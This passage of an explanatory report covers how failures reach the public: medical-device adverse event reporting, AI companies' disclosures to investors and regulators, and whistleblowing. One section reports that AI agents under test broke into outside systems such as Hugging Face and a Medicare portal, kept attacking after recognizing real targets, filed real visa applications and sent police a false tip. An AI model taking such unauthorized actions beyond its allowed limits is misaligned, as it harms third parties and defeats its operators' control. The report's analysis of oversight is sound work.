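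BD told MedTech Dive that its late reports came from a review of its service records, not from delayed customer complaints. The company said that after an inspection in March 2020, it had gone back through 2 million records dating to 2018 and reported the events it found. If so, BD looks worse partly because it made a search that other companies may never have made. But BD had the records all along, and the FDA lists service representatives' reports among the sources of complaints that a manufacturer must evaluate.

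Everhart and colleagues couldn't determine why companies reported late, but they concluded that weak enforcement may lead manufacturers to think the FDA will tolerate lateness. They recommended warning letters, a possible public list of companies with many late reports, and a requirement that every electronic report include the date the company learned of the event. A company can currently conceal a delay by leaving that date blank.

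More recent evidence suggests that the problem continues. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing* (Kenner, 2026) covers a study published in November, which found that the FDA had let some companies send "incomplete, inaccurate, and delayed" information, leading to an undercount of at least 12,000 adverse events.

### Reports the public could not see

For years, the FDA itself kept many reports out of public view. It can let a company replace individual reports with periodic summaries that contain only some of the usual details. Summaries sent under its alternative summary reporting program went into an internal file that users of MAUDE could not search.

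Kaiser Health News revealed in March 2019 that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the internal file since 2016. For surgical staplers, MAUDE received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions in 2016, while the internal file received nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. The FDA ended the reporting program in 2019 and released the older data.

The companies in the program had reported these failures to the FDA, but they still benefited from an arrangement that made their products look safer. A surgeon who checked MAUDE before choosing a stapler would have found less than 1% of the reports.

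Since August 2018, an FDA program has let eligible manufacturers report certain malfunctions in quarterly summaries. One summary can cover many malfunctions, so anyone who counts reports without reading them may underestimate the number of failures.

### Philips and the crumbling foam

In 2021 Philips recalled more than 15 million sleep apnea machines and ventilators because the foam that muffled their noise was breaking down and users could inhale or swallow the particles. According to MedTech Dive, an investigation by ProPublica and the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* found that Philips had accumulated thousands of reports before it notified the FDA. The reporters counted more than 3,700 complaints over 11 years. Philips responded that it had evaluated complaints case by case and, out of caution, had sent the earlier ones to the FDA after the recall.

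The rules require companies to evaluate complaints case by case, but this can hide a pattern. An employee who reads one complaint about black specks in a breathing tube may reasonably decide that nobody is in danger, and the next employee can treat that decision as a precedent. Under FDA guidance, a malfunction also becomes reportable if it leads the company to take corrective action, such as a recall. A company that is slow to accept that its device has a dangerous fault may therefore be slow to report the complaints that would reveal it.

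According to the FDA, Philips filed 30 reports about the foam between 2011 and April 2021. From then until the end of 2023, the FDA received more than 116,000. Many of the later reports probably came from patients who had read about the recall and connected it with an old illness, so the increase doesn't measure how much Philips had held back. The thousands of earlier complaints are better evidence because they show that the company had been told of the problem. They don't show whether the people who handled them were protecting sales or sincerely thought the foam was harmless.

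### What the database holds on AI devices

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 for a set of 823 AI devices that the FDA had cleared, an average of just over one per device. The reports were very unevenly spread. According to the paper, more than 98% came from fewer than five devices, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Its breakdown by product code suggests less concentration, since the four largest codes have 776 of the reports, or 82%. By either measure, most of the devices had few reports or none.

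Two products accounted for many of the reports. A bioMérieux system that identifies microorganisms had 319, mostly of wrong identifications, and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor had 275. Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that these are bad products, because they don't know how often people used each device, and the two companies may have reported problems more diligently than others.

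Many reports lacked basic details:

| Missing detail | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

By the paper's counts, the second figure for AI devices is 65%, still well above 43%. Missing locations matter more for AI than for a stapler, because a model that works well in one hospital may do badly with another hospital's patients. Manufacturers aren't always to blame for the gaps. DarioHealth wrote in one report that the user had refused to help it troubleshoot, and another report describes several unanswered attempts to reach the user.

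MAUDE's event categories, which are death, injury and malfunction, can also mislead. Both deaths in the sample involved users of the Dario monitor, but neither report suggested that the monitor was responsible. In another case, a patient had a negative result from HeartFlow's heart analysis and later developed serious chest pain. HeartFlow reported an injury, then traced the false negative to an analyst's mistake. Babic and colleagues treat this as overreporting because the software had not failed. But the FDA's rules count user error as a way of contributing to harm, so HeartFlow appears to have been right to report it.

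### Failures that no single case reveals

Some AI failures don't fit the form even if everyone is honest. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that estimates a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still be working properly, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But suppose it gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 of them have the disease. The device is badly wrong, yet a physician who sees one of the 70 healthy patients has no obvious malfunction to report.

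MAUDE also has no category for problems that arise when a tool is used on patients unlike those in its training data, or when a hospital's patients change over time. If a tool is so unhelpful that physicians ignore it, they have little reason to complain and the manufacturer has nothing to report.

These losses would occur even if the manufacturer had no stake in the product. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates on significant changes in training data or conditions of use, along with checks of the device's performance. Manufacturers would then have a place to report such problems, but they would also decide which changes are significant unless the FDA set the criteria.

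### Recalls with no matching report

If MAUDE worked well as a warning system, problem reports would usually appear before or around the time of a recall. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 AI devices the FDA had authorized by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them. The researchers looked for problems with each device in MAUDE and in a collection of safety notices manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries.

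| Where the researchers found a match | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Both sources | 16 | 8 |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 |
| Neither | 826 | 22 |

Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no match in either source. The evidence doesn't support the conclusion that manufacturers kept quiet about 22 dangerous products.

The researchers searched by the names of manufacturers and devices. This can miss a report if a company has changed hands, a hospital uses a product's nickname, or someone files a software failure under the name of the scanner that runs the software. If the search found only 60% of the devices that have reports, the 21 recalled devices with a match would imply about 35 with reports (21 / 0.6), leaving 8 with none. A manual search for the 22 devices without a match would give a better answer.

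A recall can also happen without an adverse event. A manufacturer may find a fault in its own tests and fix it before anyone complains, which is how a good system should work. A product sold only in the United States also wouldn't be expected to appear in European notices.

Even the number of recalled devices depends on how researchers search for them. Ren and colleagues counted 43, while a study described in Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. The two studies may have covered different periods, but a public record with consistent device identifiers would make such differences less likely.

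Ren and colleagues also looked at which kinds of problem were associated with recalls. Manufacturers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with a reported usage problem, meaning that someone had not used the device as the manufacturer expected. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers estimated that these devices had 3.3 times the recall rate of other devices, with a plausible range of just under 1 to nearly 11. The result is tentative, but it supports the FDA's reason for wanting reports of user error, which is that a manufacturer may need to change a device if many people misuse it in the same way.

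Devices whose reports contained insufficient information had about 3.1 times the recall rate of other devices, with a similarly wide range, so a vague report may itself be a warning sign. Manufacturers of 552 of the 903 devices were eligible to file grouped summaries of malfunctions, so counting reports could miss many individual failures.

### The TruDi navigation system

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 its seller Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added AI to the system. The software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

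According to Reuters, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury in the roughly three years before the change, and has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events since. The later reports describe injuries to at least 10 people between late 2021 and November 2025. Most allege that TruDi gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments, but none of the reports is confirmed.

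Two patients who had strokes after operations by the same surgeon have sued in Texas. Erin Ralph alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon during her operation in June 2022, which injured a carotid artery, a vessel that carries blood to the brain. Donna Fernihough, whose operation was in May 2023, alleges that Acclarent's president wanted AI in the product "as a marketing tool", that the surgeon had warned the company about unresolved issues, and that the company set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology.

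Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that there is "no credible evidence" linking the system or its AI to any injury. Reuters could not verify the allegations, partly because a court order protects the supporting material.

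The surgeon had consulted for Acclarent since 2014 and received more than $550,000 in fees through 2024, including at least $135,000 related to TruDi. His attorney said he couldn't comment because of patient privacy and the lawsuits. A hospital that depends on such a surgeon to notice and report a device's failures is relying on someone with a financial interest in the device. The payments don't show that he failed to report anything, and the alleged warning, if he gave it, suggests he was willing to raise problems.

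Fernihough also alleges in her suit that an Acclarent representative watched her operation. If that person was an employee and saw enough to suspect the device, the company's 30 days to report began that day, whatever the hospital did.

### Why the TruDi counts cannot settle the cause

Reports about TruDi rose from fewer than 3 a year to about 25 a year after Acclarent added AI. That is a good reason to investigate, but as with Amazon's outages, the counts mean little without the amount of use, which here is the number of operations in each period. An example with invented figures:

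| | Before AI | After AI, if use grew a lot | After AI, if use grew less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 4,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Reports | 8 | 100 | 100 |
| Reports per 1,000 operations | 2 | 2 | 10 |

TruDi is as safe as before in the second column, but has five times as many reported problems per operation in the third. Even that increase wouldn't prove that the AI was at fault. Acclarent might have changed other parts of the software in the same release, surgeons might have started attempting harder operations, or hospitals might have started reporting problems they used to ignore. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports of one event.

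To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need the number of operations performed with each version of the software and a log of what the system displayed during each failure. The company is the most likely to have both. Integra is right that the public reports don't establish a cause, but outsiders have no better data to examine.

Reuters found that the FDA received at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on its list of AI products. Only 115 of them, about 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The others may concern loose cables and dead batteries, or AI errors that the person filing the report didn't recognize.

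Manufacturers can often attribute a reported failure to something other than the AI. Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses, according to at least 16 reports. Medtronic told the FDA that "user confusion" had caused some of the incidents. It told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to problems with displaying data and declined to explain each case fully. Medtronic may be correct, and it says that none of the incidents harmed a patient. But detecting an abnormal rhythm doesn't help a physician who can't see it on the screen.

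### Concealment, confusion or weak enforcement

Poor forms can explain missing categories, and uncertain causation can explain much of the disagreement over TruDi. Neither explains why a company would wait more than six months to report an event it already considered reportable. Staff shortages, bad record systems or a reluctance to send bad news could each cause such a delay, and Everhart and colleagues' data can't show which did.

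Weak enforcement allows all these problems to persist. The FDA's capacity to examine AI devices has also shrunk. Reuters reports that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one FDA unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025, and that a second unit, which worked on AI device policy, lost about a third of its 30 staff. These people mostly helped assess products and write policy rather than pursue late reports, but their knowledge would help the FDA question a company's claim that its AI was not to blame. A government spokesperson said that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to others and is still recruiting specialists.

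In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after they go on sale (FDA, 2026). Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) describes a plan by ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, to help track AI devices in hospitals, which could be a step toward active surveillance.

A company, like a hospital department, can have a high count because it reports honestly, so stricter enforcement could backfire if the FDA targeted the companies with the most reports. Suppose one company's device fails 100 times and it reports 80, while a competitor's device fails 300 times and it reports 30. The first device would look more than twice as dangerous in MAUDE, although the second failed three times as often. BD may have faced a milder version of this problem when it searched its old service records and became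 a leading source of late reports.

The FDA could run a better test using complaint files, because manufacturers must document their decisions not to report. It could draw 200 complaints at random from a company's files and ask outside clinicians to judge whether each should have been reported, without seeing what the company had decided. As with the hospitals' infection reports, confusion alone should produce mistakes in both directions. Confusion would be a poor explanation if nearly all the company's mistakes were failures to report and were concentrated in complaints about its best-selling product, especially since the law punishes underreporting but not overreporting.

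## What AI companies disclose about their own systems

Device manufacturers are legally required to report failures, but most AI developers have no equivalent duty. Companies listed on a US stock exchange do have to report to investors through filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) checked how often AI failures that were already public also appeared in those filings.

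### What investors learn

One study took 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026, and matched 307 of them to 21 publicly listed US companies. For each matched incident, it searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the following 12 months.

| Closest mention in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A related lawsuit or investigation | 3 | 1.0% |
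| Only general language about the technology or the type of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

At most seven incidents therefore reached investors in recognizable form. Three involved General Motors, two Meta, one Tesla and one Zillow. Zillow took charges of about $304 million to close a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. The seven included none of the 57 incidents in which generative AI made an error.

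The general language was often only loosely relevant. It covered both the technology and the kind of harm involved in 84 of the 278 cases, and only one of the two in the rest. Such language has become much more common. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), an analysis of more than 30,000 filings, found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Despite this increase, investors can still read almost nothing about AI failures that have already happened.

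The search probably missed few disclosures. Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents in the last two rows and found no overlooked disclosure. That result is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 7%. Even at that rate, companies would have disclosed only about 29 of the 307 incidents (9%) to investors.

None of this shows that a company broke a filing rule. Under US securities law, disclosure depends on whether information is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For a possible event, such as losing a lawsuit, a company considers both the probability and the size of the loss. Suppose a chatbot's false statement about someone creates a 10% chance of a $50 million judgment, an expected loss of $5 million. That is 0.005% of annual profit for a company that earns $100 billion and 25% for one that earns $20 million.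 The harm to the person is the same in both cases, but only the smaller company would clearly need to tell its investors.

Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307 incidents, so most of the sample comes from companies that can absorb a large loss. Some companies had only hosted someone else's content. Every incident was already public, and no general US rule required companies to report AI incidents during the period. Chincholikar and Chawla say their data can't distinguish among these explanations. The study also can't show how often companies conceal failures that never became public.

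### Cruise and Tesla

Carmakers must report certain crashes to the government. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, got into trouble for reporting one incompletely. On October 2, 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

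Cruise staff met city, state and federal officials the next day. They played a video of the crash but didn't point out the dragging, and Cruise also left it out of its first reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before or during the meetings. Staff had planned to rely on the video to show the dragging, but a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it clearly.

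Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but did not conclude that anyone had set out to deceive them. Executives were also preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed the robotaxi for the original collision. A human driver had caused that collision but had nothing to do with the dragging, which was the part of the crash regulators most needed to know about to judge Cruise's software.

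California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, citing safety and misrepresentation, and said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. In 2024, Cruise paid penalties of $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. That November, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine. This admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's milder account.

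The penalties total about $2.1 million. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment connected with the suspension of its robotaxi business, according to Chincholikar and Chawla. The fines are less than half of 1% of that sum, so a company weighing whether to hide a crash has much more reason to fear losing its permit than the fines. It is unclear how much of the loss came from the concealment and how much from the crash, since California might also have suspended a company that was fully candid.

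In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because the company had submitted many crash reports several months or more after the crash. The agency's rules required carmakers to report many crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance within one or five days of learning about them. Tesla attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA set out to determine the cause and extent of the delays and whether Tesla still had reports to submit.

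If Tesla's explanation is right, a fault delayed its crash reports without anyone deciding to withhold them. One could test this by checking whether the fault also delayed data that Tesla likes to publish, such as how many miles its cars drive between crashes. If only the crash reports were delayed, the fault would deserve further investigation.

### OpenAI and the Hugging Face breach

In 2026 the companies that build the most capable AI models began disclosing a different kind of failure, in which their own AI agents got into other organizations' computers. The best-known case involves OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Experimental OpenAI agents broke out of a closed environment and into Hugging Face's systems. The public learned about it in stages:

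| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed it | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-July | Hugging Face | It had suffered a security incident |
| July 21 | OpenAI | Its unreleased models had caused the incident |
| Late July | OpenAI | The agents had also breached other services |
| August 5 | OpenAI, at a security conference | A timeline of events inside the company |
| August 26 | OpenAI | It had missed or failed to act on several warning signs |

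The first two rows come from *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (PYMNTS, 2026), the third from *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face* (Moon, 2026), and the last from *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026).

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face before learning what its own agents had done there. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the exchange from OpenAI's conference talk. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some login credentials. Hugging Face had already revoked them because someone had used them in an attack, which is how OpenAI discovered that it was responsible. By then Hugging Face had the evidence, and keeping quiet would have been very risky for OpenAI. The episode therefore reveals little about what OpenAI would have done if Hugging Face had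 noticed nothing.

OpenAI was slower in other cases. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government after discovering that an agent had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. It then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologized and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its investigation.

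OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki for weeks before saying anything publicly. But OpenAI sent the European Commission a serious incident report about it, even though nobody had died and the event caused no obvious serious harm. Hennis suspects OpenAI filed the report because it had just said publicly that it needed to disclose more, and so could hardly insist on a narrow reading of the law.

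### Anthropic's test incidents and visa applications

Two days after OpenAI's announcement of July 21, its competitor Anthropic began checking records of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, the company's Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems, affecting three organizations. Anthropic found all three incidents within a day. It notified the organizations on July 27, but when it published its findings on July 30 it had reached only two, neither of which had noticed the break-in.

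Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behavior matches what their developers intend. The models had been told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. That explanation blames the company rather than the product. It has some support, since the newest model stopped once it realized its target was real. However, another model kept attacking after recognizing that it was probably in a real system. SecurityWeek reports that by September, Anthropic was most concerned about the reckless behavior of a third model, Claude Mythos 5.

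The first review was also incomplete. In August, while gathering material for METR, an outside organization investigating the incidents, Anthropic found a batch of records it had missed. They included a fourth break-in, from January, which Anthropic disclosed in September.

In October, Anthropic reported a different kind of incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that a model under test was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised.

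*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the State Department about the incidents on Thursday, October 8. The next day, the company told the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on advanced AI, and published its own account that evening. According to the task force, Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September.

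Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says some cases involved federal, state and local government websites. It says Anthropic withheld the names at the organizations' request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The public learned which agencies were involved because a State Department official and the Philadelphia police spoke to reporters. The police had received a false homicide tip from an Anthropic model.

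Anthropic called the events "unintended model actions" and said they had minimal real-world impact, while the White House task force called them "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems." Each had a reason to prefer its own wording, since Anthropic has a product to protect and the task force was announcing stricter rules.

### What prompted the disclosures

These cases disprove any claim that promoters always hide failures. Anthropic told two organizations about break-ins they hadn't detected, and OpenAI filed a report it may not have owed. Still, something outside the company often came first:

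| Disclosure | What had just happened |
|---|---|
| OpenAI on Hugging Face | The victim had already gone public |
| Anthropic on its first three break-ins | OpenAI had disclosed a similar case |
| Anthropic on the fourth | It was preparing records for an outside investigator |
| Google on Gemini's break-ins at three companies | *The Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment |

Google's break-ins occurred during an outside lab's test. According to Fischer and Presta, the company waited nearly two months to tell the public.

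The visa applications are harder to explain this way, because there is no sign that the State Department had traced them to Anthropic. But misbehavior by AI models was already getting attention. In late September, Parekh (2026, *AI*) cited an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which their models had misbehaved. Anthropic also filed for a stock market listing later in October, and a failure that surfaced after investors had bought shares could have been much more expensive. The company says it is trying to report on its models' behavior more often because it believes in being transparent about them.

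OpenAI's announcement may have made Anthropic fear exposure, since hospitals, governments and customers would start asking whether other companies had the same problem. Or the announcement may have given Anthropic an idea of what to look for. Either would explain a review in late July, so the timing doesn't settle the motive. Anthropic's notifications somewhat favor the second explanation, because fear of exposure alone would give a company little reason to volunteer break-ins that the victims had missed. They don't rule out the first, because the affected organizations might have found traces later.

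Anthropic could have looked sooner. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and the search was evidently not very hard, since it found all three within a day. Anthropic acknowledged that it and its partner could have reviewed the records more thoroughly. It may have delayed because it feared what a search would find, but it may also never have occurred to anyone that the supposedly sealed test environment was connected to the internet.

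No one can infer from the disclosed cases how many failures companies keep to themselves. Most of the tens of thousands of episodes may be trivial, such as a model trying to open a web page without permission. Some of what the public knows came from outside the companies. Researchers have identified further incidents that they link to OpenAI's agents. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on August 4 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during one of the institute's tests (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

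### Thresholds and deadlines

No general US law requires a developer to disclose dangerous behavior by its models before it causes concrete harm, according to Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* Several narrower rules apply, and more will take effect in January 2027:

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
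|---|---|---|---|
| SEC rule for listed companies | Cybersecurity incidents it considers material to investors | 4 business days | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Essentially the same incidents as in California | 72 hours | From the start of 2027 |
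| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | In force |
| White House statement of October 9 | "Incidents involving their models" | Immediately | No stated penalty |

California's definition is narrow. It covers theft of, tampering with, or loss of control of a model, but only if this leads to death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases such a risk. The law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation and protects some employees who report dangers.

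In the EU, a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission says the term includes cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta point out that this guidance isn't binding. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, gives signatories 2 days to report disrupted infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

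Most of the known cases fall below these thresholds or near them:

| Event | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of Hugging Face | Below, according to state officials | Disputed |
| Takeover of the German wiki | No sign of death or injury | Probably below, according to Hennis |
| Visa applications | No sign of death or injury | No obvious serious harm |

The statement by California officials comes from GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, which recommends extending the reporting duty to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the definition that the three US states use. New York's shorter deadline will therefore not affect cases like these.

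The state rules also do not cover routine errors by ordinary products. If the hospital's scribe leaves out the penicillin allergy and the patient dies, SB 53 would not require the vendor to report the death to California unless the vendor had also developed one of the most powerful models. Even then, the omission would be hard to classify as a loss of control.

The EU comes closest to recognizing near misses. Hennis finds that the AI Act never mentions them, but the Code of Practice refers to them three times as information companies should use when they reassess risks. A developer that follows the Code may keep a good internal record of near misses without having to report each one.

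### Who decides whether an event counts

Under each of these rules, the company first decides whether an event must be reported. A listed company determines whether a cyberattack is material, and a developer determines whether its model's behavior qualifies as a critical safety incident or a serious incident. Officials can disagree only if they know about the event. California could assess the Hugging Face breach because it was already in the news. If a company wrongly decides that a secret failure falls below the threshold, its decision is normally final.

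Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. A regulator that accepted thin reports would soon receive more of them. But another developer, unsure whether it must report an incident, might conclude that reporting would invite an investigation and that reading the law narrowly and not reporting probably would not. To reduce that fear, the Code of Practice states that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing."

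The deadlines have a different weakness, which is that a company can't report what it hasn't discovered. Anthropic's cases show how much of the delay comes before discovery:

| What the model did | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When Anthropic told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins during security tests | From April | July 24 | July 27 |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | July | Late September | Early October |
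| Visa applications | May and August | Late September | October 8 |

Requiring developers to review their models' activity every week would have saved far more time than shortening the reporting deadline. A 72-hour deadline would have brought the visa report forward by a week or two at most, and the first application was by then about five months old. The Philadelphia police complained that the tip took roughly two months to detect and report, and nearly all of that time was spent on detection. Hennis notes that the Code of Practice already lists a method suited to the German wiki case, monitoring public forums for unusual patterns of use, but companies may choose which methods they apply.

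### The White House's demands

Until October, the US government relied on voluntary commitments. In late September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that committed them to controls and audits. After Anthropic's report, the Super Intelligence Force said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional." Curi and colleagues observe that the Force didn't explain how it would enforce the demand or what the penalties would be.

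The statement could make companies either more or less willing to report. The task force warned that it would not tolerate delayed notification, which makes hiding a failure riskier. But it also publicly rebuked a company that had come forward, which gives others a reason to stay quiet. Task force co-chair Andrew Ferguson also heads the Federal Trade Commission, which, Merken and Scarcella note, can pursue companies that conceal known dangers or make inaccurate claims about their safeguards. Ferguson could therefore use a developer's candid account to the task force in a case against that developer.

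The task force held its first formal meeting a few days later and put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process. The next day, three federal agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published voluntary guidance with the definitions that the statement lacked. Hoefer explains that a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. A near miss stops short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

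The visa applications probably meet that definition, as Hoefer argues, and many failures that cause no damage might too. But the guidance is voluntary, and the word "significant" leaves room for judgment. The White House's wording, "incidents involving their models," is too broad if taken literally. It could include all of the tens of thousands of episodes that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining, which is more than any agency could usefully read. Each company will have to choose its own threshold until Michael's process sets one.

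## Whistleblowers: what they reveal and what it costs them

An employee can reveal a failure that a company has kept to itself. A whistleblower is a current or former member of an organization who discloses wrongdoing or danger there to someone who could act on it. Internal whistleblowers go to a hotline, a compliance office or a senior manager, while external whistleblowers go to a regulator, a legislator or a journalist.

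Suppose an analyst on the hospital's AI team notices that her colleagues have closed 40 complaints about missing allergies by recording them as physicians' review errors. If she told the compliance office, it could reopen the cases and correct the log, but the hospital's lawyers would still decide whether anyone outside saw the result. If she went to a regulator instead, neither the AI team nor the lawyers could stop the report, but her employer would have much more reason to punish her.

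### Who exposes corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), which the *Journal of Finance* published in 2010, Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They drew the cases from shareholder lawsuits and screened out weak ones, such as those that courts had dismissed. For each case, they searched about 800 news articles to find out who had first brought the fraud to light.

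Companies' own boards and managers revealed about a third of the frauds. Employees exposed 17% of the rest, more than any other group. Auditors exposed about 10% and the SEC 7%, although checking companies' accounts is part of their job. The employee figure may be too low, because if an employee secretly tipped off a reporter, the discovery would be credited to the media.

The 17% is a share of exposed frauds, so it doesn't show how likely an employee who knows about a fraud is to speak up. Dyck and colleagues think few frauds can happen without several employees knowing, so in most of these cases people inside the company probably knew and kept quiet.

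### What happened to those who spoke up

The 216 cases included 27 employee whistleblowers, of whom 37% hid their identity (the paper's introduction says 45%). Among those who gave their names, 82% (14 of 17, calculated from the percentages) said the company had fired them, pushed them out or substantially changed their duties. These people spoke despite the risk, so employees who stayed silent may have expected even worse.

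Some employees may have been fired before they went public. Of the named employees, 29% had sued for wrongful dismissal, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the company had fired them for an internal warning or whether they had gone public in revenge. Among auditors, half of those who exposed a client's fraud lost the client within the year, compared with about 15% when someone else exposed the fraud.

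A larger study gives a less bleak picture of what happens later. Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, in *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, examined up to 1,168 people who had sued companies for defrauding the US government. In their lawsuits, the employees described how their companies had treated them:

| Company's response | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Fired the whistleblower | More than a third |
| Harassed | About 16% |
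| Threatened | About 10% |
| Demoted | About 6% |
| Did not retaliate | 21% |

The researchers found career histories for 89 of the whistleblowers on a professional networking site. On average, these people found a new job within about a year, and 52% got one at least as good as their old job. People whose careers ended may be less likely to keep such a profile.

The study also compared whistleblowers with similar employees of the same companies. The whistleblowers' annual income was $5,500 to $6,500 (7% to 9%) lower one, five and ten years after they sued. The researchers inferred income from the neighborhoods where people lived, so they could have missed losses among people who didn't move. Rank-and-file employees bore most of the loss, while middle and senior managers lost little.

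According to the lawsuits, companies opened an internal investigation in only 6% of cases. Employees whose companies had fixed the problem would have had less reason to sue, so this figure doesn't show that internal reporting usually fails.

### What makes people report

*Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples totaling 18,781 people. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more closely related to whether people said they would report wrongdoing than to whether they did. Workplace circumstances seemed the best predictor of retaliation. These correlations can't establish cause. If people with supportive managers report more, the support may encourage them, or people confident enough to report may also get on better with their managers.

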